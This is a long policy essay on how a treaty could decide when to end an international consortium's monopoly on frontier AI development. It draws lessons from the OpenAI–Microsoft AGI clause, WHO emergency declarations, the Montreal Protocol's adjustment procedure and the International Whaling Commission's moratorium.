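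Line-by-line approval by governments would suit a certifier poorly. If every government had to accept the sentence "outside development is acceptably safe", each could veto the scientific finding itself rather than object in an open vote. Governments could instead approve the question, the tests and the required level of confidence before the panel sees any results. At that point a government can't yet know which wording would produce the answer it wants, although it may have a good guess.

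### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

The closest precedent for a panel with the power to end the monopoly comes from a contract between two companies. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, and for years their agreement would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies tried to define AGI. Under a 2023 agreement, it reportedly meant systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. That is easier to verify than general intelligence, but it measures the ability to make money instead.

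*OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* points out that OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early and recovering control of its technology, while Microsoft stood to gain by making that harder. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 whatever the panel decided, so the panel's verdict mattered less than it would have under the original terms.

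The panel could only respond to a declaration by OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement describes no way for Microsoft or the panel itself to start the process. This was fairly harmless in the contract because OpenAI wanted the declaration. Under a treaty, the consortium would benefit from not requesting a verdict, so a panel that had to wait for its request might never consider ending the monopoly. Any member state should be able to request a verdict, and the panel should have to give one at fixed intervals even if nobody asks.

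The announcement doesn't explain who would choose the experts. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the two companies would appoint the panel, but had named no members and given no criteria or definition of AGI. Joint appointment makes some sense when both sides of a dispute take part. But if only consortium members chose the panel, the companies and countries excluded by the monopoly would have no say in the choice.

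The requirement for a panel to verify AGI appears to have lasted only six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that makes Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison infers that the clause has lapsed, which is a good inference because the licence is no longer exclusive and the payments do not depend on whether a panel verifies AGI.

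The two companies wanted predictability, and fixed dates gave them more of it than a panel could. The members of a consortium could also replace their panel with a date by amending their treaty, and they would probably be most tempted to do so when the panel was about to give an answer they disliked. A badly chosen date would at worst make one of the companies pay too much, but it could end a consortium's exclusivity while outside development was still dangerous.

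## What can be learned from how the WHO ends health emergencies?

The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on seems to have disappeared before it judged anything. The World Health Organization (WHO) has much more experience with a related arrangement, in which a committee of experts advises the Director-General, who decides when to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and when to declare it over.

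### From the first report to the end of an emergency

The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty in force since 2007 that covers nearly every country. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the latest version, which took effect for most countries in September 2025.

A government must notify the WHO of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO can also receive reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, and the government should send a first reply within 24 hours. The Director-General therefore doesn't depend entirely on reports from the country that bad news would hurt most.

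If the Director-General thinks an emergency is under way, he or she consults the affected country. If they agree, the Director-General needs the Emergency Committee's views only on what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee gives its opinion and the Director-General decides, so the country can delay the decision slightly but can't veto it.

The Director-General picks the committee for each event from a roster of experts. The Director-General also appoints the roster, although every country may name one person to it. At least one committee member should be a nominee of an affected country. That country can also present its case, but it can't ask to postpone the meeting. The members elect their own chair, while the Director-General convenes them, sets the agenda and supplies the information.

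An event counts as an emergency if it is extraordinary, endangers other countries through the spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General must consider information from the affected countries, a standard decision chart, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and international traffic. The treaty gives no formula for weighing these. Its latest version adds a higher category, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that also threaten to overwhelm health systems and disrupt economies in many countries.

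After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as whom to test and whether to restrict travel. Governments don't have to follow them. The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time. They cannot continue beyond the second World Health Assembly (the annual meeting of WHO members) after the declaration.

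The emergency itself has no expiry date. It lasts until the Director-General, after consulting the affected countries and hearing the committee, finds that the event no longer meets the definition. An affected country can propose an ending and argue for it before the committee, but other countries have no such right, and the committee gives its views only when the Director-General asks for them. The rules would therefore let a Director-General prolong an emergency by never raising the question, but the three-month limit on recommendations makes this difficult, because extending them means going back to the committee. A treaty on AI could similarly let exclusivity continue by default but have some necessary part of it expire every few months, which would force a review.

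### When the committee hesitates

The table covers six of the emergencies that the WHO has declared under these rules.

| Emergency | Declared | Committee's position at the time | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | In favour | 10 August 2010 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | In favour | Still in force |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | In favour, after advising against it a week earlier | 5 May 2023 |
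| Mpox, first emergency | 23 July 2022 | No consensus, nine against and six in favour | 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox, second emergency | 14 August 2024 | In favour | 5 September 2025 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | 17 May 2026 | Had not met yet; agreed two days later | Still in force |

The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020. Its members were divided, advised against declaring an emergency and suggested meeting again within days, according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). China had 557 confirmed cases on 23 January. By 30 January it had more than 7,700, and the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria for an emergency, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020). The number of cases grew about fourteenfold while the committee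 waited for better evidence, though such waiting is usually sensible.

Mpox, then known as monkeypox, produced the clearest conflict between a committee and a Director-General. In June 2022, eleven members thought the outbreak was not an emergency and three thought it was. A month later, cases had risen from 3,040 to more than 16,000, and members were nine to six against declaring an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. At a press conference transcribed by WHO (2022), he said that he had to act as a "tie-breaker", although most members had opposed a declaration. He also pointed out that the committee doesn't formally vote. Its members go round the table to see where opinion lies, since they only give advice.

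According to the WHO (2022) meeting report, members who supported declaring an emergency argued that the outbreak met all three criteria. Opponents pointed to its low severity and early signs of decline in some countries, but they also feared that a declaration would stigmatise gay and bisexual men and create needless demand for vaccines. Those two fears were reasonable, but neither concerns the definition of an emergency. The Director-General had asked whether the outbreak was an emergency, and some members were partly answering whether it would be wise to call it one. Under an AI treaty, it would be better to ask experts these two questions separately, so that everyone can see which one they disagree about.

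Many epidemiologists had wanted the monkeypox declaration sooner. ScienceInsider's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* reports that Boghuma Titanji, a virologist at Emory University, said it would have been right a month earlier. A rule binding the Director-General to the emergency committee's majority view would have delayed it further.

In 2026 Tedros became the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening a committee, as he noted in remarks published by WHO (2026). According to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), there were ten confirmed cases at that point, eight in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and two in Uganda, but early test results suggested a much larger outbreak. Tedros had consulted both governments, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment for this type of Ebola. The committee met two days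 later and agreed with him.

His suspicion was correct. By 17 November the Congolese outbreak had reached 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The declaration didn't stop the epidemic, though nobody can tell how much worse a slower start would have made it.

The treaty lets the Director-General declare an emergency before hearing the committee, but not end one. An AI consortium could copy this difference by letting one official restore exclusivity immediately after a serious incident, while requiring a committee's advice before any opening of development to others.

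### What an official adds to a committee

Tedros used his independence in 2022 and 2026 to raise the alarm earlier than a committee would have. The same freedom would be more dangerous in an official who could open up AI development, because that official could overrule a cautious committee and take the risk.

Suppose a committee is wrong one time in ten, like the panel in the earlier example, and the official judges as well as one of the nine governments, approving 90% of safe openings and 30% of unsafe ones. If their mistakes are independent, the results depend heavily on how the official uses the advice:

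| The official opens | Opens when safe | Opens when unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| whenever the committee approves | 90% | 10% |
| on his or her own judgement alone | 90% | 30% |
| if either of them approves | 99% | 37% |
| only if both approve | 81% | 3% |

The WHO's rules would permit any of these, because the Director-General makes the final decision and only has to consider the committee's advice. For an AI opening, the last row looks best, where both the committee and the official must approve. This would block about one safe opening in five, but they could reconsider it a few months later.

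The 3% depends on the official and the committee judging independently. At the WHO, the Director-General chooses the committee's members and the information they see. If an official picked only experts who agreed with him or her, the committee would add nothing, and the last row would become 90% and 30%. Someone other than the official should therefore choose the committee.

### Ending too early or too late

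The COVID-19 emergency lasted more than three years. In January 2023 the committee thought the pandemic was probably at a transition point, but it advised keeping the emergency in place and Tedros followed that advice, according to WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023). The committee changed its advice at its next meeting because deaths were falling, fewer people were in hospital and intensive care, and the population had high immunity, according to PAHO (2023), the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Its position had been "evolving over the last several months".

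COVID-19 was still spreading when the emergency ended. Tedros found that it had become what WHO called an "established and ongoing health issue". He planned to replace the temporary recommendations with long-term ones, and governments were to keep following the temporary ones until then. In practice, the change was therefore gradual, even though the legal status changed in a day.

If the test for ending an emergency is whether the danger is still extraordinary, the emergency can end because people have got used to the danger. That is fairly harmless for a disease to which most people have built up immunity. But the test would be a bad one for frontier AI, because several years without a catastrophe might make the risk feel ordinary without reducing it.

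Polio shows the opposite problem. Its emergency began in May 2014. Twelve years later, in May 2026, the WHO's expert committee unanimously concluded that the spread of polio was still an emergency, according to The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*. TravelHealthPro's *Polio* reports that the committee held its forty-sixth meeting on 30 September. Yet Bukhari (2026) notes in *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* that case numbers have continued to fall.

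Polio is at least as "established and ongoing" as COVID-19. The WHO most likely treats them differently because governments are trying to eradicate polio and don't want attention to drift away just before they succeed. That may be good health policy, but it means the emergency could continue until the last case. Similarly, a consortium that promised to end its monopoly only when the risk was gone might never end it.

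On a plain reading of the treaty, the temporary recommendations on polio should have ended by May 2015, when the second World Health Assembly after the emergency declaration met. But the Director-General extended them again in 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. The COVID-19 recommendations also outlasted their second Assembly, by about two years. The WHO may restart the count each time it finds that an emergency continues, although the treaty doesn't provide for that. Few governments had reason to object, because they could ignore the recommendations. Companies shut out of AI development would object if a consortium treated its own deadline this loosely, so an AI treaty needs to specify who can enforce the deadline.

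It is harder to find an emergency that ended too early. Mpox is the obvious candidate, because the WHO ended the first emergency in May 2023 and declared another in August 2024, but the second mainly involved a different strain, which came from Central Africa, so it doesn't show that the WHO misjudged the first outbreak. CIDRAP's *WHO declares end to mpox public health emergency* did report that the first emergency ended just as countries were preparing for a possible rise in cases from summer gatherings. In 2010, by contrast, the H1N1 committee waited to see what happened in the southern hemisphere's winter before advising an end to that emergency.

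The second mpox emergency ended in September 2025, after five committee meetings. Tedros said in remarks published by WHO (2025) that he accepted the committee's advice because of sustained declines in cases and deaths. Bloomberg Government's *WHO Ends Mpox Global Health Emergency, Calls for Vigilance* (2025) reports that the African Union's health agency was more cautious and kept its own emergency in place for the continent. The two decisions were compatible because most of the outbreak was still in Africa. A regional ban on AI development, however, would not protect anyone from a dangerous model built elsewhere.

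Health officials use a much simpler test for single outbreaks. Kenya and Nigeria, which both had Ebola cases in 2026, have started counting 42 days without a new case, after which they can declare their outbreaks over. This is twice the 21 days for which officials monitor exposed people. The test is accurate and verifiable because doctors know how long the virus takes to cause illness. Nobody knows how long a dangerous AI system might behave well before causing harm, so the length of any waiting period for AI would be mostly a guess.

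### The dispute over H1N1

The first emergency under the treaty caused the worst dispute about who was advising the WHO. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency over H1N1 influenza (swine flu) in April 2009 and a pandemic in June. Some governments had contracts with drug companies that committed them to buying vaccines once a pandemic was declared. The disease was milder than many had feared, and governments were left with large stocks of vaccine they didn't need.

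The WHO kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret until the emergency was over, saying that this protected them from outside pressure. But the secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking whether members had ties to the companies selling the vaccines and drugs.

In June 2010 the BMJ, a British medical journal, published an investigation with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. It found that some experts behind the WHO's 2004 guidance on influenza drugs had taken money from the manufacturers, and that the WHO had not disclosed this when it published the guidance. The payments didn't prove that anyone had declared a false pandemic, and the guidance came five years before the 2009 outbreak. Margaret Chan, then the WHO's director-general, replied that commercial interests had played no part in her decisions.

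In 2011, a review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, the president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence of wrongdoing and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions. It did criticise the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency committee members secret. The secrecy was meant to protect the members, but it made people suspect that the WHO had something to hide. The review recommended publishing the names and managing conflicts of interest more openly.

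The finding of no wrongdoing would have been more convincing if Chan had not chosen the people who reviewed her decisions. Under the treaty, the Director-General appoints the review committee. The committee does have some protection, because it decides by majority, dissenting members can attach their own report, and nobody may change the text without the committee's consent. The Emergency Committee has no comparable rules and only has to produce a brief summary of its meetings.

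The WHO now publishes the names and jobs of the committee's members, as on its page for the second mpox emergency. At the July 2022 meeting, an ethics officer asked each member about conflicts of interest and found none, although this check relied on the members' own disclosures. An AI certifier should publish its members' names and interests before its first decision, because people who learn about a payment afterwards will see the decision differently, even if the payment didn't influence it.

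### New rules and the American departure

WHO members agreed on the latest amendments by consensus in June 2024. They then took effect automatically for every country that didn't reject them within a set period, ten months for most. This process is much faster than the IMF's quota increase, which needs members' written consent.

In June 2024, the US State Department supported the amendments to the International Health Regulations and said that they fully respected national sovereignty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. After a change of government, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio rejected them on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline for objections, partly because they saw a threat to American sovereignty. President Trump had already ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO in January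 2025, citing its handling of COVID-19 and the size of American payments, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

The WHO could still declare the Ebola emergency four months after losing its largest funder, because its recommendations are useful to the countries that follow them even if others don't. Different countries can also be bound by different versions of the health rules for a while. Neither partial compliance nor differing rules would work for an AI monopoly, which might not survive the loss of one leading developer.

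### Why an AI opening is different

When the WHO ends an emergency, it withdraws advice. Governments can keep their own restrictions if they have scientific grounds for them, and the WHO can only ask them to reconsider. Ending an AI development monopoly, by contrast, would lift a legal prohibition, and companies might start training models within days.

The WHO can also easily reverse a decision to end an emergency. If cases rise again, the Director-General can declare a new emergency and issue new recommendations, as Tedros did for mpox fifteen months after ending the first one. He can also issue temporary recommendations after an emergency ends to stop the disease from returning. Restoring a monopoly's exclusivity would not undo the effects of opening AI development in the same way, so reviewing the decision every three months would help much more if the monopoly had wrongly been kept than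 if it had wrongly been ended.

Tedros also had better evidence than an AI certifier would have. Before he ended the COVID-19 emergency, he could look at three years of deaths and hospital admissions from around the world. An AI certifier would have to predict what outsiders would do once they were free to build, which no one can observe while the monopoly lasts. The consortium could license a few outside projects and count their accidents, but those developers would know that inspectors were watching and that a bad record would delay the opening for everyone.

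## Why did science and voting work together for ozone but not for whaling?

The WHO leaves the final decision on an emergency to one official. Under two environmental treaties, governments make such decisions after hearing from scientists, and changing the rules takes a supermajority. Governments have repeatedly tightened the limits under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The International Whaling Commission halted commercial whaling in the 1980s and promised to reconsider the ban by 1990, but its members are still arguing about it.

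### How governments change the ozone limits

At least every four years, expert panels review the state of the ozone layer, the effects of damage to it and the alternatives to the chemicals that cause the damage. Governments can then propose an "adjustment", which changes the size or timing of the cuts for chemicals the treaty already covers. The secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting. Article 2(9), in the text published by Japan's economy ministry (METI), requires the parties to "make every effort to reach agreement by consensus". If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide, as long as it also meets a second condition about who is in the majority.

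An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. The parties' 1997 adjustments were in force by 4 June 1998, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Adjustments agreed in 1997 in Montreal at the Ninth Meeting*. The IMF's quota increase, by contrast, still lacked the consents it needed almost three years after the IMF's governors approved it.

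Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties used an adjustment to turn a planned 50% cut in the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, into a complete phase-out. They also adopted an amendment that added other CFCs and two industrial solvents. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* lists the limits for one of the solvents, methyl chloroform, as 70% of the 1989 level from 1995, 30% from 2000 and zero from 2005.

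An AI treaty could use the fast procedure to lower the limit on training runs and the slow one to raise it. Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, covers "adjustments and reductions", so two thirds of the parties could in principle loosen a limit as quickly as they tighten one.

### From shares of consumption to a double majority

Under the original rule, the two thirds also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The London Amendment replaced this requirement with a double majority, so the two thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries that qualify for special treatment and a majority of the other parties.

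Suppose twelve countries belong to the treaty. Four are industrial. The largest of these uses 55% of the chemicals, and the other three use 25% between them. The remaining eight are developing countries that use 2.5% each.

| Who votes for the change | Original rule | Rule since the 1990 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the largest user | Fails: eleven votes, but only 45% of consumption | Passes |
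| The largest user and seven developing countries | Passes: eight votes and 72.5% of consumption | Fails: only one of the four industrial countries agrees |

The original rule gave the largest user a veto and also let it impose a change on all its industrial competitors if enough developing countries supported it. The newer rule prevents both, but half of the industrial countries or half of the developing countries can now block a change.

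Weighting votes by consumption would have caused more trouble over time, because a country that stopped using the chemicals would have lost its weight. Many developing countries had ten extra years to comply, so they would have held nearly all the weight once the industrial countries had stopped using the chemicals. An AI treaty that weighted votes by computing power would similarly favour whoever was training the most.

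A double majority could help with one of the problems in the nine-state example. When four chip-producing states always voted to open, 47% of unsafe openings passed under a six-of-nine rule. If an opening also needed a majority of the other five states, three of them would have to vote for it by mistake instead of two, and only 16% of unsafe openings would pass.

But the choice of groups matters a great deal. If only two of the nine members profited from the monopoly and the treaty counted them as a separate group, either could block an opening alone, because a majority of that group would require both votes.

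### Exemptions instead of looser limits

The parties have used adjustments mostly to tighten controls. Even the 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* made tightening the default, since its 50% cut would apply "unless the Parties decide otherwise" by a two-thirds majority representing two thirds of consumption. In the 1990 adjustments, reproduced in *The Marine Mammal Commission Compendium*, the parties called for a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule", so they had settled the review's direction before seeing the evidence.

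The scientific estimate of how much methyl bromide, a pesticide that growers use to fumigate soil, depletes ozone fell. According to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, governments lowered its official ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6, on a scale where the most common CFC scores one. They still extended controls on it to developing countries.

The closest thing to loosening the rules is an exemption. Industrial countries were due to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. A government nominates a use, such as fumigating strawberry fields. A technical committee then checks whether growers have a workable substitute, and the parties decide how many tonnes to allow. The permission covers a limited period, so growers who want more have to make their case again.

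This relies heavily on the committee. The people who know best whether a substitute works in a strawberry field often sell pesticides or advise those who do, and a committee without them might misjudge what works on farms. The parties can reject the committee's advice, but they include the governments asking for exemptions.

The limits don't cover quarantine treatments or the fumigation of goods before shipping, so governments don't have to justify those uses every year and have less reason to look for substitutes. An AI treaty with exemptions like those in the draft by Scher and colleagues could avoid this by giving every exemption an expiry date and a cap on computing power.

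### The one-vote margin in 1982

The whaling commission began in 1946 as a "whaler's club" of the 14 biggest whaling nations, a phrase quoted in Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026). Its founding convention aims to conserve whales and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". A binding annex, the Schedule, sets catch limits. Changing it requires three quarters of the votes cast, but a government that objects in time is exempt from the change.

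In 1972 a UN conference called for a ten-year moratorium. According to the editorial *Whither Whaling?*, the commission refused because it thought limits for each species and stock were more practical. Its membership had grown by the 1982 meeting, which 37 countries attended. They voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Abstentions didn't count, so the proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast and passed with one to spare.

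The commission promised to keep the moratorium under review and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effects on whale stocks and "consider modification", but it didn't have to change anything. Caron (1995), in *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission*, points out that the members didn't have to approve the moratorium again after the review, while repealing it would take the same three-quarters majority as adopting it. With 32 countries voting, any nine could block repeal.

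Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium, so it didn't bind them. Japan later withdrew its objection and hunted under a clause that permits whaling for research. The International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's Antarctic programme in 2014.

### How many whales could whalers safely catch?

The commission's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years on the question the moratorium had raised, and answered it with the Revised Management Procedure, a method for setting safe catch limits from imperfect data. The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* reported that the procedure would ban hunting of any population below 54% of its size before whaling began. For a population that once numbered 100,000, whalers would have to wait until there were 54,000 whales. Quotas would then be low enough for the population to climb above 70,000.

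The roughly 100 scientists on the committee unanimously backed the method, but the commission declined to adopt it at its 1993 meeting in Kyoto. The British whale expert Philip Hammond resigned as the committee's chairman, writing that the commission had treated unanimous advice "with contempt". He told the newspaper that the reasons were political.

Hammond wanted governments to accept the answer to the question they had asked, even if they then kept the moratorium for other reasons. He stressed that adopting the method would not have ended the moratorium, because the commission still had to discuss humane killing and international observers.

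A year later, the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted the method as the main scientific part of a future whaling scheme. But it barred anyone from using the method until the Schedule also contained the rest of the scheme, including inspection. Norway had already lost patience and resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its objection.

Also in 1994, the commission created a sanctuary around Antarctica, where the ban on commercial whaling applies "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales. Better evidence could lead to new catch limits under the 1982 moratorium, but in the sanctuary no finding about whale numbers can do so by itself.

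### Twelve years of talks about inspection

Negotiators then spent twelve years on the rest of the scheme. *The 'moratorium'*, by the International Whaling Commission, lists what they had to settle, such as how many foreign observers to put on whaling boats, how to track the boats, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay.

In 2004 the commission's chair proposed a package under which the moratorium would end on a fixed day. Whalers could hunt only in national waters for an initial period of perhaps five years. Several governments said the inspection measures were too weak, and also opposed any link between finishing the scheme and lifting the moratorium. Rejecting that link broke the 1994 bargain. If completing the rules would not lead to whaling, Japan and Norway had little reason to accept strict ones. But with the link, a government that opposed all whaling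 could keep the moratorium by never agreeing that the rules were complete.

Japan put its own version to a vote in 2005 and lost. In 2006 the working group reported an impasse and recommended no further collective work.

A compromise in 2010 also failed. Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, describes a ten-year interim deal in which the commission would have tolerated some whaling in exchange for much smaller catches. The moratorium would have stayed formally in place, but campaigners attacked the deal as its end, and Morishita blames this pressure for making agreement so difficult. Opponents of whaling may have given up a real reduction in whale deaths to protect a principle.

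In 2018 Japan tried again, proposing a new committee to suggest catch limits for healthy stocks and a simple majority in place of the three-quarters rule. The package needed 51 of the 68 votes cast. It received 27, with 41 against and 2 abstentions, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Day Five*.

That December Japan announced that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect on 1 July 2019 (Lent, 2019, *Withdrawal of the Government of Japan from the International Convention*). Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters but gave up hunting in the Antarctic, according to VnExpress' *Japan to withdraw from International Whaling Commission*. Its departure therefore ended the hunt that Australia had taken to court, but the commission lost Japan as a member without having persuaded it to stop.

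The latest attempt to revive commercial whaling failed in Hobart on 2 October 2026. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) describes a draft resolution from Antigua and Barbuda on the "sustainable use" of whales, which would have been a first step back to commercial hunting. Its backers included St Lucia, but it never came to a vote. Both countries had voted for the moratorium in 1982, when St Lucia's delegate insisted that it was "not a proposal for a total ban".

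### Did politics override the science?

The case against the commission rests largely on what governments said when they proposed the moratorium. Morishita, a Japanese official who later chaired the 2018 meeting, quotes several of them. In 1974 the United States asked for a ten-year moratorium because the catch data were so uncertain. In 1981 Britain said it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Yet a later UK government paper, *The International Whaling Commission*, opposes all whaling except limited hunting by indigenous communities. Whaling countries can fairly complain that Britain changed the test for ending the moratorium after the scientists had started work on it.

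Morishita also argues that the original reason for the moratorium no longer applies to some species, since the Scientific Committee has counted several hundred thousand minke whales in the Antarctic. At the 2018 meeting, Liberia objected to "blind adherence" to a measure that was supposed to be temporary, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018).

Defenders of the ban reply that the scientists answered only part of the question. Peter Taylor, of a group of independent scientists, responded to Hammond's resignation in a 1993 letter to The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*. He asked whether adopting the procedure would not have been "just as much a political act" as rejecting it. A government that adopts a catch limit has accepted that whales are a resource, which many of the commission's members dispute.

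Taylor also had scientific doubts about the method, because outside experts could hardly follow it and it looked at one species at a time. The commission had dealt with some of these problems by 1994, when its committee agreed that the concerns raised in an American review had been answered. This left Taylor's broader objection that the scientists might have correctly answered the wrong question.

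Past cheating gives the defenders their strongest argument, in my view the hardest one for whalers to answer.

The commission learned in the early 1990s that the Soviet Union had under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. False reports make any limit harder to enforce. They can also distort the science, because researchers use past catches to estimate how large a population once was. In its 1994 resolution, the commission therefore asked the committee to investigate the old figures and work out what the errors meant for future limits.

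An AI certifier that relied on developers' own accounts of their training runs and accidents would be exposed in the same two ways.

Both sides have a point, and the 1982 text contributed to the dispute. The commission's history attributes the moratorium to scientific uncertainty and "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling", but governments wrote only the first reason into the Schedule. After scientists reduced the uncertainty, the countries that had acted for the second reason still had that reason to support the moratorium, and the others felt cheated. If members of an AI consortium want exclusivity partly because they fear unemployment or concentrated power, they should put those reasons in the treaty, even if this makes the relaxation condition harder to meet.

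### What the voting rule explains

The three-quarters rule gets much of the blame for the deadlock, but the votes themselves only partly support this.

| Vote | For | Against | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982, moratorium | 25 | 7 | 78% | Passed |
| 2005, Japan's scheme, which would have lifted the moratorium | 23 | 29 | 44% | Failed |
| 2006, resolution calling the moratorium "no longer necessary" | 33 | 32 | 51% | Passed, without legal effect |
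| 2018, Japan's package | 27 | 41 | 40% | Failed |
| 2018, South Atlantic whale sanctuary | 39 | 25 | 61% | Failed |
| 2018, limits for indigenous hunting | 58 | 7 | 89% | Passed |

Japan would have lost in 2005 and 2018 even under a simple majority. Only the 2006 vote, which Herro reports in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*, might have had a different legal result. If a simple majority had been enough to lift the moratorium, and every government had voted the same way, the moratorium would have been lifted by one vote and whaling would have resumed. The high threshold has also worked against opponents of whaling, who have repeatedly failed to win a South Atlantic sanctuary.

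The default rule matters more. If the moratorium adopted in 1982 had been set to lapse in 1990, each renewal might have required three quarters of the votes. Under that rule, if the 41 countries that opposed Japan in 2018 had all voted to renew, they would have been ten votes short, and the moratorium would have ended even though 60% of the voters wanted to keep it.

Under both the Montreal Protocol and the whaling commission, restrictions continue by default if governments do nothing. Governments that did nothing under the Protocol still had to make the cuts already scheduled, and the scientists mostly advised tighter limits, so the default and the advice both favoured restriction. In the whaling commission, the default kept the ban, but the scientists produced a method for allowing some hunting.

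Ozone is a weaker precedent for ending an AI monopoly than its success suggests. The ozone treaty's parties showed that scientific advice and a supermajority can tighten limits quickly, but they have not had to declare a banned chemical safe and let companies start making it again. Ending an AI monopoly would mean lifting a restriction, which is the kind of decision the whaling commission has faced for more than thirty years.

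### Substitutes, money and a common aim

Governments accepted the ozone limits in the first place because industry had something else to sell, not because of the voting rules. The London Amendment created a category of "transitional" substances, which were less damaging replacements for CFCs, and at first governments only had to report on them. A company that lost its CFC market could still do well selling the replacements.

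Substitutes helped the whaling moratorium too. Mongabay reports that commercial whaling was already declining by the 1970s because whales were scarcer and consumers wanted other products. Several national fleets had stopped whaling before the ban, so their governments gave up little by voting for it. The countries that kept whaling wanted the meat or the tradition, so substitutes for whale oil could not meet their needs.

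Financial aid also helped the ozone agreement work. The London Amendment set up a Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of qualifying developing countries. If one of these countries received too little help to comply, it could notify the secretariat, and the other parties couldn't start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had considered the matter at a meeting. Rich countries therefore knew that underpaying would weaken the controls.

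Japan's coastal whaling towns got no comparable offer. Japan asked for a small minke whale quota for four of the towns, and the commission refused year after year because the towns would sell some of the meat. Compensation might not have satisfied people who saw whaling as part of their culture, but a fund could have shown who needed the income and who would refuse any amount to stop whaling.

The ozone treaty also gave governments a reason to join. Its members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside it, and later exports to them. A country that rejected the controls on one chemical counted as an outsider for that chemical, unless the members found that it was complying anyway. A country that rejected an amendment could therefore lose part of its trade.

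The whaling commission has no enforcement powers and for years depended on American law instead. According to Caron, if the United States government found that a country was undermining the commission, it could ban fish imports from that country and had to cut the country's fishing rights in American waters by at least half. Such threats often worked, and in 1974 they led Japan and the Soviet Union to accept the next season's quotas. But one government decided when to use them, and their force depended on how much fish the other country caught in American waters or sold to Americans.

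The most important difference is probably that the ozone parties agreed on a goal. Since 1987 the treaty's preamble has named the elimination of the chemicals as its ultimate objective, so scientists and engineers only have to advise on how quickly to phase them out. Members of the whaling commission disagree about whether commercial whaling should exist.

The same commission can work well when most members share an aim, as its 2018 vote on indigenous hunting shows. The same scientists advised it and the same three-quarters rule applied, yet the new limits passed by 58 votes to 7. Under the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, these limits can renew every six years from 2026 if the Scientific Committee advises that they will not harm the whales. The country concerned must also supply the required information on time and not request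 a different limit. Several Latin American governments objected to the automatic renewal, and Chile wanted to remove it, but it spares hunters a new political fight every few years when the science has not changed.

A consortium could renew licences for low-risk outside projects in the same way, if a panel found that they had done no harm. Making a full opening automatic would be unwise, because there might not be time to review a mistaken one. A mistaken whale quota kills some whales, but it can be corrected at the next review.

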